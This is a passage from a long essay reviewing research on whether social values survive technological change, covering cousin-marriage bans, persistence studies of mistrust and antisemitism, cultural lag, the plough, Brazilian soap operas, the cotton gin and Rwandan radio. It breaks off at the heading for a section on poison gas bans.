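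The researchers tested this account by counting how many years each country had spent under the Western Church's marriage rules, adjusting for migration after 1500. They compared the count with the strength of family institutions and with 24 measures of how people think and behave. One measure is whether people think someone should lie in court to protect a friend whose reckless driving killed a pedestrian. Another is the number of New York parking tickets that United Nations diplomats left unpaid when immunity meant they didn't have to pay.

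Longer exposure to the Western Church was associated with more individualism and more fairness and trust towards strangers. The correlation between exposure and a scale combining 17 of the measures was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. With an extra 500 years of exposure, trust in outsiders relative to family, friends and neighbours was about 0.9 standard deviations higher. Exposure to the Eastern Church, which adopted some of the same marriage rules but enforced them without enthusiasm, had no consistent association with these traits.

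Countries differ in many other ways, so Schulz and colleagues also compared regions within the same European countries. The pattern held, but an extra thousand years was associated with a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for countries, because individuals' answers vary much more than national averages do. Still, the history of a person's region is a very weak predictor of how much they trust strangers.

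The pattern in Italy is stronger. Provinces with twice the rate of cousin marriage donated about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 28. In the provinces with the most cousin marriage, fewer than 30% of households used cheques, compared with more than 60% where there was almost none. The result for blood donations held after controlling for years of schooling and the borders of the old southern kingdoms, so the gap between northern and southern Italy does not fully explain it.

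In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019), the economist Benjamin Enke found a similar division using anthropologists' records of how tightly families in different societies were organised. In societies with tight kinship, people tended to trust their own group and distrust outsiders, and relied on loyalty, shame and revenge to keep one another in line. In societies with loose kinship, people relied more on universal rules, guilt and a willingness to punish wrongs done to others. Enke treats these as two working moral systems that sustain cooperation on different scales. Someone who lies in court for a friend may be following a norm of loyalty that his neighbours would punish him for breaking.

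In *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), Harvard University's announcement of the work by Schulz and colleagues, one of the researchers, Jonathan Beauchamp, says that looser family institutions aren't better, because close families provide a financial safety net. If Schulz and Enke are right, people who became fairer to strangers also gave up some of their ancestors' obligations to cousins, which is hard to count as passing norms on faithfully.

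### Three Scandinavian countries or one?

Statistics of this kind count every country as independent evidence, but Norway, Sweden and Denmark have closely related languages and much shared history. If their common ancestors already had fairly loose family ties, all three countries may have inherited the trait, and they would be closer to one case than three.

In *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, Passmore and Watts checked how much shared ancestry affects the link between the Western Church and family structure. They first reproduced the finding that each extra century under the Church is associated with family institutions that are weaker by 0.23 standard deviations. When they used a family tree of the world's languages to account for shared ancestry, the figure fell to 0.06. They regard this result as a first pass, and the tree was a rough one that a computer built from words for 40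 concepts. They did not test the link between family structure and trust.

Their historical objections may be more serious. Monogamy was probably common in Europe from the Neolithic, thousands of years before the Church existed. Very little evidence survives about how ordinary Europeans married before the Church's bans, so bishops may have written down a change that was already under way. The measure of exposure has a related problem. It counts only years in which leaders had put the marriage rules into effect, and leaders may have been more willing to do this where family ties were already loose.

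The same difficulty affects the other comparisons. Trade may teach people to be fair to strangers, but traders may also prefer to do business where people are already fair. Peace and prosperity in a region might also encourage both trade and fairness. According to Harvard's announcement, researchers don't yet know whether trust makes countries rich or wealth makes people trusting. Adding more countries would not help much to tell these explanations apart, because they all predict the same correlation.

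A survey of existing societies also leaves out the ones that failed. Suppose many peoples acquired a dangerous weapon, and those without norms to control it destroyed themselves or fell to their neighbours. Everyone left to survey would have both the weapon and the norms, so the two would seem to always arrive together.

### What the historical record shows about the order

Historical records can at least show what came first. Seshat is a databank in which historians and archaeologists record features of past societies, such as population, government, weapons and religion, from the first farmers to the industrial age. In 2019 the Seshat team published a paper in *Nature* on whether belief in moralizing gods had helped societies grow. They used records of 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, and reported that moralizing gods tended to appear *after* large increases in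 social complexity, usually in societies of more than about a million people. Belief in these gods could not have caused this growth, though it might have helped to hold large empires together afterwards.

Bret Beheim and colleagues (2021) found that the Seshat team's analysis had changed "unknown" to "absent" in about three-fifths of the entries on moralizing gods. People without writing leave few traces of what they think their gods punish, and small, early societies seldom had writing, so this change almost guaranteed that the gods would appear late. When Beheim and colleagues removed these entries, they found that the gods appeared before the rise in social complexity instead of after it, but they doubted that the data could settle the question. The Seshat team retracted the paper in 2021.

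Several of the critics, including Henrich and Lang, had argued that moralizing gods helped societies to grow, so they had a stake in the answer, but the error was real. The Seshat team then expanded the data, handled the gaps differently and again concluded that moralizing religion had not driven the growth of complex societies. In this analysis, warfare between groups, supported by farming and herding, helped to produce both complex societies and moralizing religion. That would explain why large societies and moralizing gods so often occur together even if neither caused the other. Since we can't ask people who left no writing what they believed, the answer may never be much more certain than it is now.

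Weapons are easier to date than beliefs because iron blades and bridles survive in the ground. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Peter Turchin and colleagues (2022) used Seshat to test 17 possible causes of social complexity, drawn from the main theories. They measured complexity by a society's size, its levels of hierarchy, and how specialised its government was, including whether it had full-time officials, judges and written laws. They compared more than 100,000 combinations of conditions to see which best predicted later complexity. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

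This is better evidence than a survey of living societies, because the predictors come before the outcome. But they need not be its cause. In a region with good land and many rival states, the rivalry might lead to the adoption of horses first and large governments later. The result also concerns institutions. It doesn't show that people treated strangers any better, since a government with judges and written laws may still be thoroughly unfair.

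### If weapons came first

If Turchin and colleagues are right, larger states formed partly in response to the danger created by cavalry and iron. A small kingdom could not hold off thousands of mounted archers. In this violent form of cultural group selection, rulers had a better chance if they united many towns, taxed them and kept a standing army, which required officials, laws and some way to stop their subjects from fighting one another.

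On this account, norms eventually caught up with weapons in one respect, because subjects of the same empire could travel and trade more safely than their ancestors. But people who lived after the horsemen arrived and before states that could resist them had grown up were exposed to the danger without that protection. The new institutions also restrained violence mainly within the state, and they made it possible to use iron and cavalry against outsiders on a larger scale than before.

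Armies and tax systems also require obedience, so larger-scale cooperation often came with kings, conscription and slavery. Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, in *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, add that forces other than competition between groups shape norms. Powerful people within a society can establish norms that mainly benefit themselves, and ideological groups with enough force can maintain extreme ones. Henrich and Muthukrishna list foot-binding among the harmful customs that social pressure has sustained. It lasted for centuries in China, which for much of that time was among the most technically advanced societies in the world.

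Norms of restraint can also lose when groups compete without fighting. Chudek and colleagues describe three peoples in Guatemala. The Itza Maya hold beliefs that favour conserving the forest, and these spread to their Ladino neighbours through the Itza's prestige. But the Q'eqchi' Maya, who have tightly knit cooperative institutions and norms that helped them produce more for the market, are expanding at the expense of both groups.

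If Schulz and colleagues are right, the order was different in medieval Europe, where the Church's marriage rules came before the trust in strangers on which large markets depend. The change took most of a thousand years. The Church did not ban cousin marriage in order to make banking possible, so even this favourable case owes a lot to luck.

In both histories, many groups could fail while others survived. States that organised badly against cavalry disappeared, and neighbours could copy the states that survived. Competition between groups can therefore produce better institutions only if some groups survive a new weapon and can learn from the mistakes of the others.

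## Statistical studies of values that last for centuries

A shopkeeper in Accra may treat strangers fairly because of the market she works in now or because of something that happened to her ancestors. Surveys of living people can't easily separate these explanations, so economists have tried to do it by starting from a dated event and testing whether it still affects people's values today. These *persistence studies* bear directly on fidelity because the centuries they cover include the arrival of printing, steam power and electricity.

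### How a persistence study works

Researchers first link people to the event, either through the place where they live or through their ancestry. They then compare people whose towns or ancestors had more and less exposure to it. In its simplest form, the comparison estimates the equation

trust = a + β·(exposure to the event) + (effects of other measured differences) + (everything else)

where β is the change in trust that goes with one more unit of exposure among people who are otherwise alike. The "other measured differences" are rival explanations such as schooling, religion or city life. The study of the medieval Church's marriage rules had much the same design.

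Researchers can't measure every rival explanation, so they also look for an *instrument*, something that changed people's exposure to the event but couldn't have affected their descendants' values in any other way. If trust today varies with the instrument, the event is the most likely reason.

### Mistrust after the slave trade

Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, asked whether Africans whose ancestors suffered most from slave traders trust other people less. Nunn (2011), in *Empirical Evidence on the Long-Term Impacts of Africa's Slave Trades*, puts the slave trade at about 12.7 million people across the Atlantic and 1.1 million across the Indian Ocean between 1400 and 1913.

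At first most captives came from wars and large raids. Later, people also kidnapped or tricked their neighbours, partly because they could exchange captives for guns and iron weapons to protect themselves. In the 1840s a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken about 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%. Nunn and Wantchekon propose that suspicion spread because suspicious people fared better in such conditions, and that parents then passed it on to their children.

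The researchers used a 2005 survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries, who said how far they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council, own ethnic group and other groups. They scored each answer from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot") and compared the scores with the number of slaves taken from the person's ethnic group, relative to the size of its land. People whose groups had lost more people by this measure were less trusting on all five questions. When the measure was one standard deviation higher, trust was 0.10 to 0.16 points lower. The effect is modest, and the slave trade accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours.

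Groups that already distrusted one another may have sold more captives, or colonial rule may have reduced trust later. The result held when Nunn and Wantchekon controlled for malaria, early cities, colonial railways and missions. They also used the distance between a group's historical homeland and the coast as an instrument, and found an effect of similar size. Groups further inland lost fewer people, and their descendants are more trusting. Living near the sea might affect trust for some other reason, so they looked for the same pattern in ten Asian countries and in a survey of people in Chile, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but did not find it.

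Low trust might also be a sensible response to bad courts and dishonest officials, in which case no value need have survived. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon looked at people who live outside their ancestral homeland, about 45% of the sample. These people keep their upbringing but live under different local courts. How heavily the slave trade affected a person's ancestors mattered roughly two to four times as much as how heavily it affected the place where the person now lived. This suggests that families passed on most of the mistrust. The study can't rule out that slavers caught more of the people who were trusting by nature, which could have lowered trust without anyone teaching mistrust.

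### Hatred in German towns

When the plague reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and some towns murdered their entire Jewish community. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) compared these towns with others where Jews lived but no one attacked them. Of the 325 towns they had records for, 72% had a pogrom during the plague. They then looked at the same towns after the First World War, when antisemitism rose across Germany.

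In the 1920s, mobs attacked Jews in 19 of the 232 towns that had a plague-era pogrom and in one of the 88 that did not. The rate was about seven times as high in the first group, but only 20 towns had attacks. If two more of the 88 towns had had one, the rate would have been only two to three times as high.

Other measures show the same pattern. In 1928, when the Nazi Party still campaigned mainly on its radical and antisemitic views, its vote averaged 3.6% and was 1.4 percentage points higher in towns with a medieval pogrom than in other towns. Readers in the towns with a pogrom also sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. In 1938, rioters damaged or destroyed synagogues in 94% of these towns and 79% of the others. The link with Nazi votes had disappeared by 1933, when many people voted for the party for other reasons.

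Voigtländer and Voth also compared each town with the two nearest towns that had the opposite record of plague-era pogroms, typically about 20 miles away. Wertheim, for example, had a pogrom, while Königheim, six miles away, did not. In 1928 the Nazis won 8.1% of the vote in Wertheim and 1.6% in Königheim. Across the whole sample, comparing neighbours gave results similar to those of the simpler comparisons.

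Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. For generations, many townspeople must have learned to hate a group they had never met. Passion plays accused Jews of killing God, and church carvings showed them in degrading poses. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on Jews every year until 1968. Printing, one of the period's great gains in know-how, helped spread the same images.

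### Self-government in Italian towns

Trust and cooperation may also last. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, the emperor lost control of much of northern Italy, and people in many towns swore to help one another and govern themselves. In *Long-Term Persistence*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2016) tested the political scientist Robert Putnam's theory that these free cities left behind more *civic capital*, meaning shared beliefs and values that help people cooperate when each is tempted to leave the work to others.

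The researchers measured civic capital by the number of non-profit organisations per person, whether a town had an organ donation association, and how often its schoolchildren cheated in a national mathematics test. Former free cities did better on all three measures. They had 25% more voluntary associations than other northern towns. The result held when the researchers excluded the larger cities and when they controlled for income. Towns that had stayed free for longer also did slightly better. An increase of one standard deviation in the length of independence was associated with 2.5% more non-profit organisations.

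Good harbours or fertile land might have made towns both independent and civic-minded. Guiso and colleagues tested this by comparing towns with and without bishops, because medieval towns in the north were more likely to become free cities if they had a bishop. In the south, Norman kings were strong enough to prevent free cities from forming. If bishops had settled in places with natural advantages, towns with bishops should have more civic capital in the south too. They don't, and neither do northern towns that first received a bishop after 1400. Guiso and colleagues acknowledge that this does not completely rule out geography.

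The free cities' own institutions disappeared centuries ago, so something else must have passed on their influence. Guiso and colleagues suggest it was people's confidence that their own efforts make a difference, which they found to be stronger among schoolchildren in the former free cities. A child with this confidence may later be more willing to join a blood drive or a neighbourhood committee.

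### Where traditions weaken

Medieval pogroms did not predict later antisemitism everywhere. The link was close to zero among members of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities in northern Germany, and weaker in southern towns that were more open to trade. It was also weaker in towns that grew quickly after 1750. Those towns grew mainly because outsiders moved in, who had not learned the local hatreds as children. Before 1820, migrants made up only about 2% of the population in each generation, so most people in a typical small town were descended from those who had lived there during the plague.

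Trade itself may not have made people tolerant. The southern trading towns were about as antisemitic overall as other southern towns, although their medieval records were weaker predictors of which ones would be antisemitic. Voigtländer and Voth therefore put more weight on migration.

Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), argue more generally that some traditions weaken because old rules are less useful to people whose environment keeps changing. Suppose a farmer can plant on the date her grandmother used or use part of her crop to find the best date. The right date yields 10 sacks of grain, the wrong one yields nothing, and experimenting uses up 2 sacks. If v is the chance that the climate has changed enough to make the old date wrong, following tradition yields 10(1 − v) sacks on average and experimenting yields 8, so tradition is better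 as long as v is below 20%.

Giuliano and Nunn used climate records going back to the year 500 to estimate how much the climate varied from one generation to the next where people's ancestors lived. People whose ancestors had experienced more variation said that tradition mattered less to them, and their customs had changed more. Among Indigenous peoples in the United States and Canada, for instance, those from more variable climates were less likely to still speak their ancestral language.

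New technology also changes people's environment, often faster than the climate does. If the argument extends to technology, we would expect people to hold on to old rules least when their capabilities grow fastest, which is when anyone who wants the rules passed on faithfully would most want them to last. But a farmer finds out at harvest whether her grandmother was right, while a townsman who believed that Jews poisoned wells, in a town where no Jews lived, had no comparable way to discover his mistake. Beliefs that are this hard to check might survive rapid change better than useful ones do.

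### Two hundred towns or two regions?

The economist Morgan Kelly argues that the results of many persistence studies could have arisen by chance much more easily than reported. Neighbouring places resemble one another, so they are not independent evidence. Norway, Sweden and Denmark, for example, may not be three separate cases.

Suppose a country has 100 towns in the north and 100 in the south. In the Middle Ages, either the north or the south happens to adopt a certain saint. Centuries later, for unrelated reasons, either the north or the south takes up cycling. A researcher who compares the 200 towns will always find a perfect correlation between the saint and cycling, because either all of the saint's towns cycle or none of them do. A standard test treats the towns as 200 independent observations, so the correlation appears very unlikely to be an accident. But there were only two regions,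 and the saint and cycling had an even chance of ending up in the same one.

The same problem arises with real customs, which do not divide so neatly, whenever the historical event and the modern attitude both vary gradually across a map. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly replaced the historical variable in well-known studies with artificial noise that was similar in nearby places but unrelated to history. The noise often explained the modern data at least as well as the real variable did. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he added simple controls for regional trends, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

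Nunn and Wantchekon had anticipated part of this objection. They recalculated their margins of error to allow for similarity between places less than five degrees apart, or about 550 kilometres, and the margins barely changed, though this adjustment would miss similarity over longer distances. Their instrument, distance from the coast, is also vulnerable because it may correlate with anything else that changes steadily as one goes inland. The comparison of people who had moved is more reassuring because it takes account of where they live now, though neighbouring ancestral homelands may still be similar.

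The German study is less vulnerable to this criticism. A broad regional trend can't easily explain why Wertheim differed from Königheim, which is in the same region, and the result held across many such comparisons. The Italian study is somewhere in between. Guiso and colleagues compared towns only within the north and allowed for differences between areas, but they relied less on comparing close neighbours. Values may still persist if Kelly is right, but a very small reported probability of error should persuade us less than a careful comparison of places that are close together.

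### What counts as lasting

If the German result is right, a value can last through the introduction of the printing press, the factory and the railway, but this does not show that people's values generally stayed the same.

Persistence studies mostly measure differences between places, which can last while the values themselves change. Suppose hatred of Jews stood at 8 on some scale in Wertheim and 4 in Königheim during the plague, and later fell to 4 and 2. Wertheim would still be twice as hostile, and a study would show strong persistence, although hatred had halved in both towns. The overall level of antisemitism in Germany did change over time. Antisemitic parties won significant shares of the vote in the 1890s but were nearly insignificant by 1914, and antisemitism surged after the war. The pattern across towns outlasted these swings but was far from fixed, since more than 90% of the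 towns with a medieval pogrom had no attack on Jews in the 1920s.

The African study also begins with a value that was not passed on faithfully. If Nunn and Wantchekon are right, people in the raided regions had once been more trusting, and ocean-going ships and firearms helped make trust dangerous. These new capabilities changed the old value, and the mistrust that replaced it lasted for more than a century after the slave trade ended. Values there would therefore look stable to someone who started measuring in 1900, but someone who started in 1400 would also see the earlier loss of trust.

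Researchers also choose what to study, and a finding that a medieval event still predicts attitudes today may be easier to publish than a finding of no connection. Other studies have traced modern attitudes about women's work to the use of the plough, but we can't work out from such findings, however many there are, what share of old values survived. Voigtländer and Voth themselves point out that attitudes to homosexuality, working women and premarital sex have changed radically since the 1960s. To estimate how often values last, researchers would have to list the values people held in, say, 1350 before checking which ones survive. The list would include hatred of Jews and the civic pride of the Italian towns, but also the belief that a lord may own the labour of his serfs.

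## Studies of values after new technologies

New technology is one possible reason that some of the values people held in 1350 disappeared. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that technology usually changes first and that customs and institutions adjust after a delay, which he called *cultural lag*. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he thought that social problems mostly arise during this delay, when one part of a culture has changed but the parts connected to it haven't.

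His standard example was the car. The encyclopedia article *Cultural Lag* explains that cars soon went much faster than earlier vehicles, but people took some time to change how they built roads. Americans also had to develop driving tests, speed limits and a habit of wearing seat belts. In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, compared with fewer than two a century later. Better cars and hospitals account for part of the improvement, and new rules also helped. People could work out these rules gradually because each crash killed only a few people.

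To confirm Ogburn's theory, we would need to find that a new tool came first, that the rules changed later, and that the change made them fit the tool better. Cases where the rules changed first or never adjusted would count against it. Ogburn accepted that religion or custom sometimes changes first, and gave early Buddhist India as an example. He could also say that any rule that hasn't adjusted yet is lagging, so the theory is hard to refute unless we specify how long the delay should last.

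It is also unclear who decides what counts as a good fit. A factory owner in 1900 might have complained that his workers' habits lagged behind his machines, while his workers might have complained that safety laws were what lagged. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* notes that critics attacked the concept of lag as subjective, and that it let social scientists appear impartial while they took sides. An early review of Ogburn's book, *Social Change*, found his account of lag convincing but objected that he treated culture as separate from human action. The objection is useful because a lag consists of particular people who go on thinking or behaving as they did before.

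### Sexual norms after better contraception

American attitudes to premarital sex lagged behind behavior. Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014), in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, report that 6% of American women in 1900 had had premarital sex by age 19. By 1968 about 40% of 19-year-old women had, but just 15% of women told pollsters it was acceptable or only sometimes wrong. By 1983 the figures were 73% and 45%.

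The researchers attribute the change to contraception. They estimate that the yearly risk of pregnancy for a sexually active teenager fell from 72% in 1900 to 28% in 2002, because methods improved and more teenagers used them. In their account, a child born outside marriage could ruin its mother and cost the parish money, so parents, churches and courts taught girls to be ashamed of premarital sex and punished people who had it. Between 1710 and 1750, premarital sex was the charge in 69% of all criminal cases in New Haven, Connecticut. As the risk of pregnancy fell, parents and churches had less reason to stigmatize premarital sex.

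Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process. Parents in the model choose how much effort to put into teaching their daughters shame, and the daughters weigh the pleasure of sex against the shame and the risk of pregnancy. When the researchers entered the historical fall in the risk of pregnancy, the share of girls who had premarital sex rose from 26% to 64%. When they kept parents' teaching at its 1900 level, the share still rose to 53%. Most of the rise in the model therefore comes from girls responding to the lower risk, and the rest comes from parents relaxing their teaching.

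In the model, attitudes lag behind behaviour only because the population includes older women who grew up when the risk was higher. This would explain why the lag lasted decades, since opinion could change fully only when one generation had replaced another.

The model shows that better contraception could have caused the change, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The researchers chose some of the model's numbers to match the modern United States, and its starting figure of 26% is far above the real 6%. They also describe a case in which law may have changed sexual behaviour without any new device. In 1804 the French Civil Code stopped the authorities from asking who had fathered a child, and around the same time hospitals had to start accepting abandoned babies. In 1816 about 40% of births in Paris were outside marriage, though many of the mothers had probably come to the city to give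 birth.

The American figures fit Ogburn's theory well, because many people came to approve of what they or their children were already doing. It is harder to say whether parents passed on their values faithfully. A mother in 1900 and her great-granddaughter in 2000 may both have wanted to protect their daughters from poverty and disgrace, and the great-granddaughter may just have had a better way to do it. But some people in 1900 thought premarital sex was a sin whatever its consequences, and most of their descendants do not share that value.

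### A norm that outlived the plough

Technology can also create a norm that lasts long after people stop using it. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had this effect on the position of women. Ploughing takes a strong grip and upper body to control the plough and the animal that pulls it, and is dangerous to do while looking after small children. Hoes and digging sticks are easier to combine with childcare. So where people ploughed, men did more of the farm work and women worked more at home, and people came to believe that women naturally belonged in the home.

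Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether women's work today is related to their ancestors' use of the plough. They used anthropologists' records of more than 1,100 ethnic groups, about 14% of which used the plough before they industrialised. They matched these groups to the languages people speak today to estimate what share of each country's population is descended from plough users. After controlling for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies, they estimated that women's labour force participation in 2000 was about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everybody's ancestors used the plough than in one where nobody's did. Average participation across all countries was 51%.

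Societies that already kept women at home may have been more willing to adopt the plough. To test this, Alesina and colleagues used the land's suitability for different crops as an instrument for plough use. Ploughs are more useful for wheat, barley and rye, which require farmers to prepare large fields quickly, than for sorghum and millet. Societies on land suited to the first three crops were more likely to use the plough, and the countries where their descendants live have less equal gender roles today.

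However, the instrument has a weakness, because the type of land may affect women's work in ways unrelated to ploughs. Land suited to sorghum and millet made little difference to whether people adopted the plough, but women's participation was about 19 percentage points higher where everyone's ancestors had lived on such land.

Plough use also varies little within Europe or within sub-Saharan Africa, so the study is open to Kelly's objection that many neighbouring places may amount to only a few cases. The result held when the researchers left out either region. It was weaker when they compared ethnic groups living in the same districts of eight countries. In that comparison, women whose ancestors had ploughed were about 4 percentage points less likely to work. The researchers found no clear difference in Mongolia and the Philippines.

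The best evidence that families passed on the norm comes from some 57,000 daughters of immigrants to the United States. These women grew up under American laws, and probably few of them needed a plough. Women whose fathers came from a country where everyone's ancestors had ploughs were 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than women whose fathers came from a country where nobody's ancestors did. Among married women the difference was 9 points. For some of the daughters, neighbours from the same country may also have helped to maintain the norm.

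If Boserup was right, the plough replaced one set of norms with another, and people kept the new norms long after most of them had stopped farming. The replacement counts against fidelity and the persistence counts partly for it, as with mistrust after the African slave trade. Ogburn might say that gender roles have lagged behind the move to tractors and office work, but a lag that can last for centuries doesn't help us much to predict when a norm will change.

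The norm has also weakened a great deal. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% to 46%, although most Americans' ancestors had used ploughs. Some of the difference between groups remained while the general level changed, as with hatred of Jews in German towns.

### Smaller families on television

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no programme to reduce births and for a while banned advertisements for contraceptives. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television grew from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and people of all classes watched the evening soap operas of one network, Rede Globo.

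The families in these programmes were much smaller than real ones. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 soap operas and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had only one. Many of the writers opposed the military dictatorship and used their plots to criticise traditional values, although Globo was the dictatorship's favoured network.

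Globo's signal reached different places in different years, so the researchers could compare births before and after its arrival. In places with the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.6 percentage points lower, or about 6% lower than average. The effect was larger among poorer women, less educated women and women over 25. The researchers found no clear effect on younger women, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later.

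Birth rates did not begin to fall until Globo's signal arrived, and governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours. Both facts make it less likely that Globo expanded first into places where people already wanted fewer children. A second network, which showed mostly Mexican and American programmes, had no clear effect on births. Parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to name their children after characters in that year's soap operas. La Ferrara and colleagues concluded in their 2012 paper that the programmes themselves, and not just the presence of television, had influenced people.

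This looks like prestige-biased transmission, with viewers copying admired characters they would never meet. It also shows how a value can spread without know-how, since a farm worker could learn from a soap opera to want two children without learning to do its heroine's job. But a 6% effect explains only a small part of a fall of more than half. The census also recorded births, not attitudes, so some women may already have wanted fewer children and learned from television that they could stop having children.

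Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) used surveys of attitudes in 180 villages in rural India from 2001 to 2003, during which 21 of the villages got cable television. After it arrived, women reported having more say in their own lives, and they became less likely to prefer sons or to think it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife. These changes appeared much faster than Ogburn's theory would suggest. With only 21 villages getting cable, though, the estimates are uncertain, and some women may have learned from television what an educated interviewer would like to hear. Even if they meant what they said, their husbands may not have changed their behaviour.

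### The cotton gin

In these cases people gave up an old norm or adopted a new one. A new technology can also strengthen an existing cruelty by making it more profitable. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, made it much quicker to clean the kind of cotton that grows across the inland South. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 0.7 million in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

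These numbers alone don't show that the gin caused the growth. The enslaved population grew about 2.5% a year, mostly through births, because Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808. The free population grew even faster, partly through immigration, so the enslaved share of all Americans fell from about 18% to 13%. The gin better explains where people were enslaved and how much their owners could earn from them. Planters and slave traders, often separating families, moved roughly a million people from the older slave states to the Deep South, where many had to grow cotton.

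Historians disagree about how much of this depended on Whitney's machine. British mills with new spinning machines needed far more cotton, and planters already had simpler gins, so someone else would probably have invented a better one. Slavery also expanded in nineteenth-century Cuba and Brazil, where the main crops were sugar and coffee. Slavery in the United States would probably have lasted for some time without the gin, but cotton gave slaveholders much more to lose from ending it. In the North, where slavery was less profitable, every state had ended it or begun to do so by 1804.

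Slaveholders' views of slavery changed along with their profits. Many leading Virginians of the revolutionary period owned slaves but called slavery an evil that they hoped would disappear. In 1837 the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". Cotton was one reason for this change, and another was that abolitionists were attacking slavery more fiercely and its defenders had to answer them.

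In Ogburn's terms, the slaveholders' values had adjusted to a new machine. Their beliefs fitted their economy better than before, in the sense that they no longer had to feel uneasy about a practice that made them rich. A norm that has caught up with a technology therefore does not necessarily restrain it.

### Radio in Rwanda

In the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The radio station RTLM, which began broadcasting in 1993, encouraged the killers and let the extremists address a large part of the country at once. Radio did not create the hatred behind the genocide, since Hutu had already massacred Tutsi in the early 1960s.

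The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much the radio station RTLM increased participation in the Rwandan genocide. Rwanda is hilly, so one village may receive a signal that a hill blocks from another nearby. He compared such villages using local court records, and found that more people were later prosecuted for taking part where reception was better. He attributed about a tenth of all participation to RTLM. Much of this effect came from organised militias and spread to neighbouring villages, including ones with poor reception.

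Critics think the broadcasts mattered less. The political scientist Scott Straus (2007) pointed out that the places where the killing began first did not closely match the station's range. Most of the convicted killers he interviewed said they had joined because other men came and pressed them to, and few cited the radio. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of killing, because witnesses may have been more willing to come forward in some villages than in others. The broadcasts could still have had a modest effect, since a man who never listened to RTLM could have joined because of neighbours who did. Even on Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, though, about nine-tenths of the participation had other causes.

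Rwandans later used radio to promote reconciliation instead of violence. In an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009), some communities listened for a year to a radio soap opera about reconciliation, while others listened to one about health. The reconciliation programme changed what listeners thought other people expected of them, for example about marriage between groups, but had little effect on their own beliefs. Radio may therefore change norms more easily than values. This could help explain how propaganda leads people to violence without persuading them, because a man may join in if he thinks his neighbours expect him to.

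### Forty years of the World Values Survey

We can't tell from a handful of famous cases how technology usually affects values. The World Values Survey gives a broader picture. Since 1981, researchers have asked people in a growing number of countries about subjects such as religion, authority, divorce and women's rights.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used these surveys to argue that economic development changes values in a fairly predictable way. People who grow up poor and insecure tend to value obedience, religion and loyalty to their own group. As technology and trade make life safer, their children and grandchildren put more weight on what Welzel calls *emancipative values*, such as personal freedom, equality between the sexes and a say in public decisions. Inglehart and Welzel expected most of the change to come as younger generations replaced older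 ones, which would also produce the kind of delay Ogburn described.

Their theory concerns a general increase in wealth and security, not any one invention, so it is compatible with a technology making some people's lives less secure, as the cotton gin did for the enslaved. They also found that religion and history still influence values, which tend to differ between countries with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox or Confucian past even when those countries are similarly rich.

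Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) examined surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries' values moved further apart, even as phones and television spread. This counts against the idea that modern technology pushes everyone towards the same values. Values about tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the period, as Inglehart and Welzel would expect. Over time, countries also became more like their geographical neighbours.

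So far, the surveys fit better with the view that people can adopt much the same technology and still change their values at very different speeds, or in different directions. Cultural lag could still explain the gap if rich Western countries changed first and the others will follow. In that case, the gap should start to close as poorer countries become richer. Four decades may be too short to rule this out, since American attitudes to premarital sex took most of a century to change.

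## Case histories of weapons bans, from gas to aerial bombing

A delay of decades between a new technology and the norms for its use is especially dangerous when the technology is a weapon. Governments have tried to shorten the delay by banning weapons, sometimes before anyone had used them. The results of these bans bear directly on sufficiency.

A *restraint norm* is a norm against using a technique or weapon one has. Non-use alone is poor evidence of such a norm. Armies no longer use war elephants, but only because elephants are no longer effective in battle. An army may also hold back a weapon because it has too few or because the enemy would retaliate in kind. The best evidence comes from states that had a weapon and didn't use it, even though they would have gained by using it and had little reason to fear retaliation.

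How people break a norm can also be evidence of who holds it. Like the hunter who hides his kill, a government that gasses a town and denies it probably expects others to condemn the attack. The denial suggests that those others hold the norm, even though it did not restrain the government or save anyone in the town.

### Poison gas up to 1945

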